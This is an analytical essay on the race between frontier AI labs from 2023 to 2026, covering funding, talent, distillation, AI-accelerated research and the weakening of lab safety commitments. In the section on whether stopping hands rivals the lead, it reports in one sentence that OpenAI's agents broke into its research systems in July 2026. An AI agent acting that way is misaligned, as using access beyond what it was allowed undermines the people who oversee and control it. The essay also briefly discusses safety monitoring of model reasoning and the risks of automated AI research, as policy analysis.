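Anthropic released Claude on 14 March (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Claude*), the same day OpenAI released GPT-4. By then Google had reportedly bought about a tenth of Anthropic for $300 million. In September Amazon promised to invest up to $4 billion, according to the business blogger Louzon, and in October Google agreed to add up to $2 billion. Anthropic had tried not to start the race, but it now had the money to keep competing, and Google was financing a competitor of its own lab.

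New competitors appeared too. The Chinese company Baidu showed its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023. Elon Musk registered xAI that month, announced it in July and released its first chatbot, Grok, in November.

### From a research norm to a contest for users

Before ChatGPT, labs saw little to lose by holding back a chatbot. OpenAI's own staff thought the product might seem boring, and Meta's failures suggested that the public would notice the errors most. After ChatGPT, every executive knew that tens of millions of people wanted such a product and would forgive many of its mistakes. Users could also become loyal to whichever chatbot they tried first, so a lab that waited now risked losing them to a competitor.

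Anthropic had kept Claude back to avoid starting a race. Once someone else had started one, waiting no longer served that purpose, so Anthropic could release Claude without abandoning its reasoning. Amodei explained the decision in much the same way. Mallaby concludes that "the incentives for gradualism crumbled" as soon as consumers embraced ChatGPT.

Sarah Myers West, who runs the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, called the result "a race to the bottom" in late 2023. She worried that companies were releasing products before anyone fully understood how they behaved. The releases also had benefits. Outsiders could now study systems that only the labs had been able to test, and politicians started paying attention.

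### The call for a six-month pause

On 22 March 2023, eight days after GPT-4's release, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter. In it, the institute asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause had to be public and verifiable and include all the key developers. The institute called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't agree quickly. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules that outside auditors could check.

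The letter quoted OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published a month earlier, which had suggested that leading developers might at some point need to agree to limit the growth of compute. The letter responded, "That point is now." More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Musk, who had registered xAI two weeks before the letter came out. A few DeepMind researchers signed, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not.

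Critics objected for different reasons. Altman said the letter lacked "most technical nuance about where we need the pause". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who had warned about superintelligence for two decades, thought it asked for far too little and wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors, who had written a well-known critique of large language models, argued that the letter distracted from harms AI was already doing to workers and minorities. West made a similar argument later that year. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, said a pause would benefit China. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, argued that only governments could enforce a pause and that it would be a terrible idea for them to halt technologies they didn't understand.

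No lab announced a pause. The terms were hard for OpenAI, the leader, to accept because it would have had to stop at GPT-4's level while its rivals were free to catch up. The letter didn't provide for anyone to inspect the labs or punish violations, and no government stepped in. In April, Altman said OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, so for a while the company may have done roughly what the letter asked. But it continued to build products on GPT-4, and in May Google announced that it was training Gemini.

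That same month Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It didn't require them to do anything specific. Leaders of the labs didn't publicly call for a slowdown themselves until more than three years later.

### Stopping a lab from inside

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Altman. He joined a video call with Ilya Sutskever from a Las Vegas hotel and found the three independent directors on the call too (The Japan Times, 2023). The nonprofit's board had kept full legal control of the company as it became more commercial (Fortune, 2023), so it had the power that DeepMind's founders had spent years trying to get for an independent board.

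An OpenAI executive told staff that the directors had fired Altman over a "breakdown in communication" and that the decision had nothing to do with safety, according to a memo reported by Fortune. But some of the communication had been about safety. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* reports that Altman told the board a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4, and that Toner later learned it had approved only one. Altman also failed to mention that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. Toner had co-written the CSET report, which contrasted Anthropic's delay with the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have caused. Altman had complained to her that the report harmed the company.

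*The Atlantic* reported that Sutskever had become worried about commercialisation, and that many people on the alignment team thought GPT-4 had been released too quickly. The board chose Emmett Shear as interim chief executive, a job he held for about two days. Two months before his appointment, he had said that AI development should slow from a speed of 10 to one or two.

Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Many stood to lose money, because investors were about to buy shares in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion. The directors gave little public explanation, so staff had no strong reason to side with them. The board's merger talks with Anthropic failed, and Altman returned within five days.

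A better-prepared board might have done better, particularly one that could point to a specific danger. Even so, the board's main power was to dismiss the chief executive or let the company collapse. Neither would have stopped the work, because a board can restrain a lab only to the extent that its staff can't continue elsewhere. "We are below them, above them, around them," Nadella said that week. Microsoft had the chips and the rights to use OpenAI's existing technology, and it was about to hire OpenAI's staff.

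### How much turned on one decision

Someone would probably have released a popular chatbot soon even if OpenAI had waited. OpenAI already sold access to GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, so other companies could build chatbots with it. Google had LaMDA, and former Google engineers had opened Character.AI to the public in September 2022. OpenAI also planned to release GPT-4 with chatbots early in 2023. On the narrow question of whether such a product would appear, the evidence favours Mallaby's view that the race was coming anyway.

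The timing of the public contest and the shock it caused were less certain. If OpenAI's executives had kept to their plan, the contest might have begun in March 2023 instead of November 2022. If they had launched a tool for meetings or coding, as some staff wanted, it might have drawn far less attention and alarmed Google less. The LessWrong reviewer takes the opposing view that particular people caused the race. That seems too strong as an explanation of why chatbots were released, but more reasonable as an explanation of how hard the companies then pushed one another.

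Going first also did not secure OpenAI a lasting technical lead. ChatGPT kept its large audience, with 800 million users by November 2025, but Quartz's *ChatGPT changed the world* compared the changes in technical leadership to musical chairs. Mallaby told Axios, in *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race*, that Google "counterpunched so effectively" that OpenAI had its own code red at the end of 2025.

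Three and a half months is also short compared with the time safety work might need. In Bostrom's example, the work that could only be done once a system was nearly finished took six months. One company could have provided part of that time in 2022 by waiting, but the others would have had to wait too, and they would have needed a way to know that a rumour about a rival was false.

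## What drives the race, 2023 to 2026

After 2023, the labs had reason to hurry even without rumours. Training a better model had become so expensive that most labs could fund it only by selling access to their previous one or by convincing investors that they would soon be ahead. Rivals often matched a new model within weeks.

### Money and chips

A lab with a better model wins customers and spends the revenue on chips to train its next model. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) calls this a flywheel. By his figures, OpenAI's revenue was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold.

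Investors strengthen the effect by giving the most money to whichever lab seems to be winning. In February 2026 Anthropic announced that it had raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. In May it raised $65 billion more at $965 billion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). That valuation put it ahead of OpenAI, which had raised $122 billion in March at $852 billion.

Growing this fast is expensive. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, about 12 times the figure a year earlier, but *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports operating expenses of $17.5 billion. The company mainly blamed compute bought at short notice, which costs much more than compute under multi-year contracts. To get cheaper capacity, it has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on compute and infrastructure.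 *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that this total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion of expected compute payments.

At the third quarter's rate, $895 billion is about 13 years of revenue, though this exaggerates the burden because revenue grew 47 percent in that quarter alone and the payments fall due over many years. Still, a company with such commitments can't easily choose to grow slowly. It also has to keep improving its product to hold its prices. Nolan notes that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

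OpenAI had made even larger commitments a year earlier, which Altman put at about $1.4 trillion over eight years in November 2025. He expected the company's annualized revenue to be just over $20 billion by the end of that year. Google can pay for much more of its AI work from its other businesses. Its parent, Alphabet, had revenue of more than $400 billion in 2025 and told investors in February 2026 that it planned $175 billion to $185 billion of capital spending that year. Karpathy had warned Musk about this advantage in 2018. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates that capital spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since GPT-4's release.

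Labs rarely leave chips this expensive idle, even when they want to be careful. In August 2026 OpenAI moved its GPT-6 Astra model into more secure computing environments because of its hacking abilities. Over the next week, the number of chips used for models of that class fell 59 percent. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that other models took up about 85 percent of the freed capacity, so OpenAI's total use of compute barely changed.

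The need for so much money keeps most newcomers out, but it hasn't left one lab dominant, partly because the companies that supply the leading labs also compete with them. InterCapital, an investment firm, lists Anthropic's main compute deals. In April 2026, Amazon agreed to invest up to $25 billion more in Anthropic, which promised to spend over $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. Google is due to supply Anthropic with Google's own AI chips from 2027. Anthropic also pays SpaceX, which owns xAI, $1.25 billion a month to use its data centres.

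Google's four model releases in seven weeks that autumn don't suggest that it was relaxed about coming second, although its stake in Anthropic should have made it more so. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a stake in a rival lowers enmity, and Google makes money if Anthropic wins. Capital seems to be pushing the industry towards a few very large labs, each with backers who stand to lose too much if it slows down.

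### People and what they know

Researchers take methods with them when they change jobs. A lab may spend months learning which of a hundred ideas improve a model, and a researcher who leaves can tell a new employer which ones to skip. California, where most American labs have their headquarters, does not enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. In London, Google DeepMind has reportedly paid some departing researchers to stay out of the industry for up to a year, which suggests how long it thinks their knowledge remains valuable.

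John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who helped launch ChatGPT, moved to Anthropic in August 2024. Six months later he left for Thinking Machines Lab, which Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, had started. Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence, which planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. This plan resembled Hassabis's old idea of a secluded team, but several much larger labs were now ahead of Sutskever's.

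Labs pay a great deal to reverse such losses. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas had left Google after it refused to release their chatbot. In August 2024 Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion to license their company's technology and bring both men back, and Shazeer became one of the technical leaders of Gemini. In 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new superintelligence lab. Altman said Meta was offering his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's technology chief replied that only a few senior people had received offers of that kind, but *The New York Times* reported that one 24-year-old researcher accepted about $250 million over four years.

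Meta spent heavily on hiring, but more than a year later it was fourth on Arena, behind Google, and had no model at the top of the main indexes. The hiring did bring it back into the competition after a disappointing 2025. High pay probably helps a rich company catch up more than it helps the leader extend its lead, because the leader's staff are the people other companies most want to hire. Some researchers also care about more than pay. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, found in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way.

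### Fast following

A lab can also catch up without hiring anyone. Google researchers, including Shazeer, published the transformer in 2017, and nearly every large language model since has used it. The big American labs now publish much less, but rivals still benefit from knowing that something works. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, but did not explain in detail how it trained the model. Four months later DeepSeek released a similar model, R1, and published its weights and a description of its training.

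Distillation is a more direct way to follow. The follower sends many questions to a stronger model, records the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. This is cheaper than starting from nothing because the follower can copy good answers instead of doing the difficult work of finding them. It needs one or more accounts with access to the stronger model, but not the model's weights. DeepSeek openly demonstrated the method with its own model, R1. It trained smaller models from Alibaba and Meta on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with R1, and they became much better at mathematics and coding.

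Labs try to stop rivals from distilling their models. OpenAI hid o1-preview's reasoning from users, and The Next Web reports that it did so mainly to keep the reasoning useful for safety monitoring and secondarily to prevent distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. A lab can block accounts, but it can't keep a model's answers secret while selling the model to millions of customers.

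Distillation transfers only what appears in the stronger model's outputs, and the follower still needs its own compute and engineers. A copy may do well on common tasks and badly on unusual ones. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that when researchers at Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from their own jobs, the open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks. Test scores may therefore make followers look closer to the leaders than they are.

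Open-weight models spread abilities further because other developers can train them for new purposes. These models also limit what the leading labs can charge. All three ways of following the leaders favour many labs over one.

### How long a lead lasts

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many tests into one scale, so it can compare models released years apart. GPT-4 led the index for about a year after March 2023. The next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed hands 17 times after GPT-4 lost it in early 2024, and that the typical model kept it for about seven weeks.

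Some of those changes were a lab replacing its own model. Globaia, a site that charts Epoch's data, counts 12 times that the record passed from one lab to another by late 2026. So since GPT-4 lost its lead, a lab has held the record for a little under three months at a time, on average.

The record rose from 122 points with GPT-4 to 174 in November 2026, or about 1.2 points a month. In late October, Mantell and Stewart put Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both at 169 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 166. At that average rate, the three-point gap is roughly two and a half months of progress. Gaps this small are also uncertain, since Epoch had given Astra 166 soon after its release, three points lower than in October.

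In November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 raised the record by five points, equal to about four months of progress at the average rate. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about a week later, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) names both models as the index's leaders. A week is too short to copy a model, so the two companies must have been working towards similar results at the same time, with similar chips and methods and people who had often worked together before.

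A single score also hides differences between the leaders. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra led Epoch's mathematics index in September with 170, while Anthropic's Fable 5.1 led in software engineering by 167 to 164. Kan and colleagues found in November that GPT-6.2 Astra was still poor at software engineering, despite coming first overall in their test. Each lab can lead in something and keep the customers who need it, which makes it easier for several labs to survive.

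### AI that speeds up AI research

All these leads were short, but people did most of the research then. With recursive self-improvement, the leading lab would also have the best AI system for doing research, so its lead could grow instead of shrinking.

The labs were already using AI heavily in their research by the summer of 2026. OpenAI calculated that in mid-August its research organisation was getting 3.1 workdays from AI agents for every human workday. Before June, the agents had contributed less time than the people. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day on agents, and the heaviest users more than $7,000. But a day of an agent's time isn't worth a day of a good researcher's. More than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed a person to step in at least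 once, and the agents did very little high-level planning.

The best outside evidence on what this does to progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR received no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the analysis.

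METR's main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, which includes models that Anthropic hasn't released. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but it wouldn't have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

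METR attributed perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, a figure it called substantially uncertain. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, though it thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025. Reasoning models such as o1 may be one such factor. Epoch AI had earlier found that their scores were rising two to three times as fast as those of other models. However, they first appeared about a third of the way through METR's comparison period, which therefore already includes some of their effect.

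Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. The tests mostly have clear answers, and Anthropic's models score close to the maximum on many of them.

Readers also can't check most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The concern is reasonable for a lab in a race, but the redactions leave the public depending on METR's judgement about how fast the race is going.

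### From a doubled pace to a large lead

A doubling of overall progress would mean that AI is helping researchers by much more than a factor of two, because progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from better methods. Suppose each used to contribute half. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total, or two and a half times as fast if they used to contribute two-thirds. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, makes this argument in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) and allows for a range of two to three.

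Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. In a simple model that weights the two equally and holds experimental compute fixed, doubling the rate of discovery takes four times as much work, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. She calls the figure very uncertain, though Anthropic's staff informally report a similar figure of about twelve.

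A more cautious calculation gives a lower minimum. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. METR (2026) estimated that this alone implied each researcher's output had more than doubled, provided the new code was as good and as concise as the old. For example, if coding used to take half of a researcher's time, METR's simplest model multiplies output by the square root of eight, or about 2.8. That is well below ten, but it covers only coding and an earlier period.

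Faster research doesn't automatically lengthen a lead. One lab might follow the same path as another, three months behind. If the leader's pace doubles, in three months it makes as much progress as it used to make in six, while the follower makes only three months' worth. The gap in ability is now twice as large. But then the follower's pace doubles too, and it covers that larger gap in the same time as before, so it is still three months behind.

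The same delay matters more when progress is faster. With a tenfold speedup, a three-month delay would equal 30 months of progress at the old pace, or about 35 points on Epoch's scale. That is two-thirds of the distance from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5.2. If superintelligence could give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, three months might then be enough to gain it.

Several things could prevent this. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers saw early signs that it might soon. Experiments still need chips, and new ideas may get harder to find faster than AI improves at finding them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. However, Anthropic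 redacted the analysis behind that finding too.

OpenAI's figures also suggest that Anthropic isn't the only lab speeding up. As long as the leading labs accelerate at about the same time, AI research makes the race faster without producing a winner, so each lab has a strong reason not to start late.

### "If we stop, others will not"

Many people at the labs believe that stopping alone would only hand the lead to someone else. If the race is a stag hunt, where each lab would rather stop if the others did too, this belief is self-fulfilling, so evidence that the other labs are racing doesn't show that they would keep racing if they expected everyone else to stop.

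Anthropic held back its chatbot in 2022, but OpenAI released one. This is limited evidence for the belief that if one lab waits, another will go ahead, although OpenAI seems to have hurried because it didn't know that Anthropic was waiting.

The other test suggests the opposite. After OpenAI's agents broke into its research systems in July 2026, the company paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks. It still released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and Astra entered Epoch's index in first place, two points ahead of Anthropic's best model. So OpenAI didn't lose the lead by pausing briefly. But two weeks is much shorter than a typical lead, so we can't infer much from it about a lab that stopped for six months.

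Some people at the labs also think slowing down would be dangerous. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants the industry to slow down, but he wrote in September that the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models was "the need to build defensive systems". Kahn calls this circular, because the proposed defense against powerful AI is more powerful AI. The argument is less circular if someone else is going to build the dangerous system anyway, so it depends on the same belief about rivals.

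### The argument about China

Axios reports that American labs and officials fear a slowdown would give China the lead. This concern differs from the one about domestic rivals because American courts and regulators can't restrain a Chinese company. It became much more prominent in January 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 model surprised investors. Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day. That July the White House called its AI plan *Winning the Race*.

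China did not start the contest between the American labs. Altman proposed OpenAI as an alternative to Google two years before the Chinese government published its plan to lead the world in AI, and Google declared a code red over ChatGPT months before Baidu showed a chatbot. China's ambitions influenced Brockman's 2017 plan for OpenAI, but the lab was already asking for thousands of chips to keep up with Google.

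An argument can be a good reason to continue a race that began for other reasons. The strength of this one depends largely on how close the Chinese labs are. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the gap between open-weight and closed models is a rough measure. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had been about four months behind the best closed ones, up from its earlier estimate of three months, with an average gap of eight points. In cybersecurity the gap was six to seven months in October.

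In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 distinguishes between how long ago the leader had the follower's current ability and how long the follower will need to reach the leader's. A follower that is eight points behind and gains 1.2 points a month will need nearly seven months to reach the leader's current level, even if the leader was at the follower's level only four months ago. Scaling01 nevertheless thought that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had made the American lead less clear. The comparison leaves out the American labs' unreleased models, and including them would widen the gap.

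Compute is China's main weakness. The United States restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the lack of chips was a bigger problem for his company than money. Epoch estimated in May 2025 that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's known large AI clusters and China had 15 percent. Labs with fewer chips can run fewer experiments and fewer agents to speed up research. If AI-driven research becomes the main source of progress, this shortage could hurt Chinese labs more than it has so far.

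Distillation complicates the argument further. If Chinese labs learn partly from the answers of American models, faster American progress also speeds up China's, and an American slowdown would leave them less to copy. They could still improve through their own research, which DeepSeek has shown is very good, so it's reasonable to fear that China would catch up during a long American pause. A later dispute over slowing down was about exactly how long a slowdown the American lead would allow. The evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that American labs have to move as fast as they do now because China is right behind them, since the companies right behind each of them are other American labs.

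### Why no lab has pulled away

So far, knowledge of how to build frontier models has spread between labs faster than money could concentrate it in one. GPT-4 kept its lead for a year because few other companies had trained anything so large. By 2024 several had the chips and experienced staff to do it, and no later discovery has stayed with one lab for long. Investors backed the leader but also funded its challengers, sometimes at the same time.

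A lab that used its best model mainly for its own research could weaken several of these forces at once. Rivals couldn't distil the model without access to it, or judge how far behind they were. If agents did most of the research, a departing researcher might also know less about how the latest methods were found. There is already some evidence of this shift. Mowshowitz reports that the estimate of Anthropic's acceleration rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 once METR included the latest internal models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold for automated research, though Anthropic had not concluded this at the time.

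A lab that keeps a model private, however, gives up the revenue that would pay for its chips. A company with $895 billion of commitments can hardly afford that for long. Google could do it more easily because advertising would pay for the chips. A financial crisis could also help Google by reducing its competition, since labs that depend on investors would lose their funding.

A runaway leader would also need its suppliers to cooperate. Anthropic rents much of its compute from companies that own rival labs, and its contract with SpaceX allows either side to leave with 90 days' notice.

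## What competition did to safety commitments, 2023 to 2026

Competition changed what the frontier labs were willing to promise about safety, and Anthropic cited it when it dropped its best-known promise. Readers can see changes in these promises by comparing versions of the labs' published policies. It is harder to show whether competition also made the labs less careful in practice, because nobody knows how long a lab would have tested a model if it had no rivals.

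Most of the promises are in company safety frameworks. In these frameworks, a lab names an ability that would make a model dangerous, sets a threshold for it, and commits to adding safeguards or stopping if its tests show that a model has reached the threshold. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. Google DeepMind became the third lab to adopt one in May 2024, according to the newsletter post *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

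OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three abilities: making biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and improving AI itself. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives meaningful help to a novice trying to make a known weapon. OpenAI then needs strong safeguards against misuse before it releases the model. A model reaches Critical if it could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI promises to "halt further development" of such a model until it has determined which safeguards would be sufficient. For AI research, one sign of a Critical model is that, for several months, developing a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

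OpenAI decides for itself whether a model has reached a threshold. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do, the company's leaders can reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees them.

The company faced this decision in August 2026 over the hacking abilities of the unreleased GPT-6 Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI (2026) said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent. But it didn't halt all development, and it released Astra 27 days later. The framework led OpenAI to respond quickly and publicly, but the response was milder than the halt it had promised for a model that had definitely reached Critical.

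### Promises that depend on rivals

A lab that halts on its own may fall behind, so all three labs have made some of their promises depend on what others do.

OpenAI added its clause in April 2025, 16 months after introducing the original framework (OpenAI, 2023). If another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards", OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first confirm that the danger had really changed and judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's, which is a low standard if the rival has almost none. Critics of the clause included Max Tegmark (Fortune, 2025), president of the Future of Life Institute, which had published the 2023 letter calling for a pause.

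Although the 2025 revision weakened OpenAI's Preparedness Framework in some ways, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the newsletter AI Lab Watch, called the new version clearly better than the old one, partly because it addressed the danger from misaligned models inside the company. The post still found it too vague to be much of a commitment.

Google DeepMind considers rivals' models when deciding whether a release is safe enough, though it has no separate clause about rivals. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) says that if other public models are about as capable and have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". The company doesn't promise to announce when it relies on this argument, or to stay more careful than the rival. It can also judge a model's weights adequately protected if their protection matches what others give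 similar models.

An earlier version (Google DeepMind, 2025) warned that the company's adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. The current version keeps the milder point that these safeguards protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection".

The argument about marginal risk has some force for terrorism, but much less for loss of control. If terrorists can already get everything they need from one unguarded model, a second model of the same ability adds little risk. But every badly aligned system is a separate danger, and a rival's carelessness doesn't make a lab's own system any safer. Google DeepMind seems to accept this. Its safeguard criteria for releasing a model that could automate AI research don't mention what rivals have done.

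### How Anthropic dropped its pause

Anthropic had promised the most, so it had the most to take back. Under its original Responsible Scaling Policy, the company would pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI. The promise had exceptions, including a footnote in the October 2024 version that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones, since Anthropic's own contribution to the danger would then be small. OpenAI's clause came six months later and rests on much the same reasoning.

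On 24 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) released a rewritten policy without the pause. Semafor reports that one executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In a statement quoted by Firstpost, the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. This is the best-documented effect of the race on a safety commitment, because the company itself named competition as a cause.

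The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if careful labs paused and others didn't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Yet it also writes that this situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause because of what it expected its rivals to do.

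Besides facing competition, Anthropic changed its commitments partly because it had found it hard to write detailed lists of safeguards for abilities that no model yet had. It now prefers to require a convincing argument that a model is safe. A lab with no rivals would have had the same difficulty, but it wouldn't have needed to drop the pause to solve it.

Anthropic still promises to delay in some cases. One is when it has, or will soon have, a model that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. This is close to the leader's rule in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where a lab takes as much care as its lead allows. Anthropic will also delay to match its competitors if all those with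 such models can show that they are safe. It does not promise to delay when a careless competitor is close behind, the situation in which a race does the most harm, though it would "strongly consider" doing so.

### Shorter tests and late reports

The most direct evidence about testing concerns OpenAI. In April 2025 The Decoder noted reports that the company had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. The *Financial Times* reported that month that testers had six months to test GPT-4, but some had less than a week to test o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI was about to release. The newspaper attributed the change to competitive pressure.

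OpenAI's explanation was that it had become more efficient. It wrote that it could now release better models more often, so it needed automated tests that could keep up, with deeper checks from time to time. A week of automated testing may cover much of what people once did by hand over months, but one person who had tested GPT-4 told the *Financial Times* that some dangerous abilities came to light only two months into the work. A tester with only a week can't make discoveries that take that long, even with many automated tests running alongside.

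Companies also published safety reports late, or not at all. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 and published its model card, a short account of the model's tests and limits, about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a safety report, saying it wasn't a frontier model. xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 and promised a final version within three months, but took about six. Hurry plausibly explains all of these, but none of the companies gave it as a reason.

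Other changes look suspicious but have reasonable explanations. In October 2024, Anthropic doubled the longest interval between its full assessments from three months to six. It said the shorter interval had made its teams run frequent tests when they should have been improving them. In May 2025, Anthropic decided that a stricter security standard need not cover sophisticated insiders, eight days before it released its first model under that standard. It argued that the main danger at that level came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, not from the few employees who could steal a model. The timing doesn't prove that Anthropic made this argument to meet its deadline.

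In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, also made voluntary promises to the White House, which included having outsiders test their models before release and protecting the models' weights. Nine more companies joined later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, but the average was a little over half. On protecting weights the average was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. A company can guard its weights well without publishing the details, so these scores are a better measure of how much companies disclose than of how careful they are.

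At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts 12 companies that had published one, so at least eight of the 20 had not at the time. The leading American labs had all published theirs, and most of the companies that hadn't were further from the frontier. If competitive pressure were the main reason for breaking the promise, one would expect the opposite.

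Labs began making formal safety commitments during the race. None had a framework for them before ChatGPT, and a dozen did by 2025. Competition, or the public alarm that came with it, may therefore have led labs to write more safety rules and also left them less time to follow those rules.

### Pulling rivals upward

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) accepts that commercial competition can push standards down, but he thinks a lab can also use it to raise them. He calls this the race to the top, in which Anthropic shows that a careful practice is possible and market forces then push other companies to adopt it. He stresses that the term doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds the unsafe kind.

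Recruiting is the force Amodei describes in most detail. Many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He has sometimes seen customers and the media have a similar effect.

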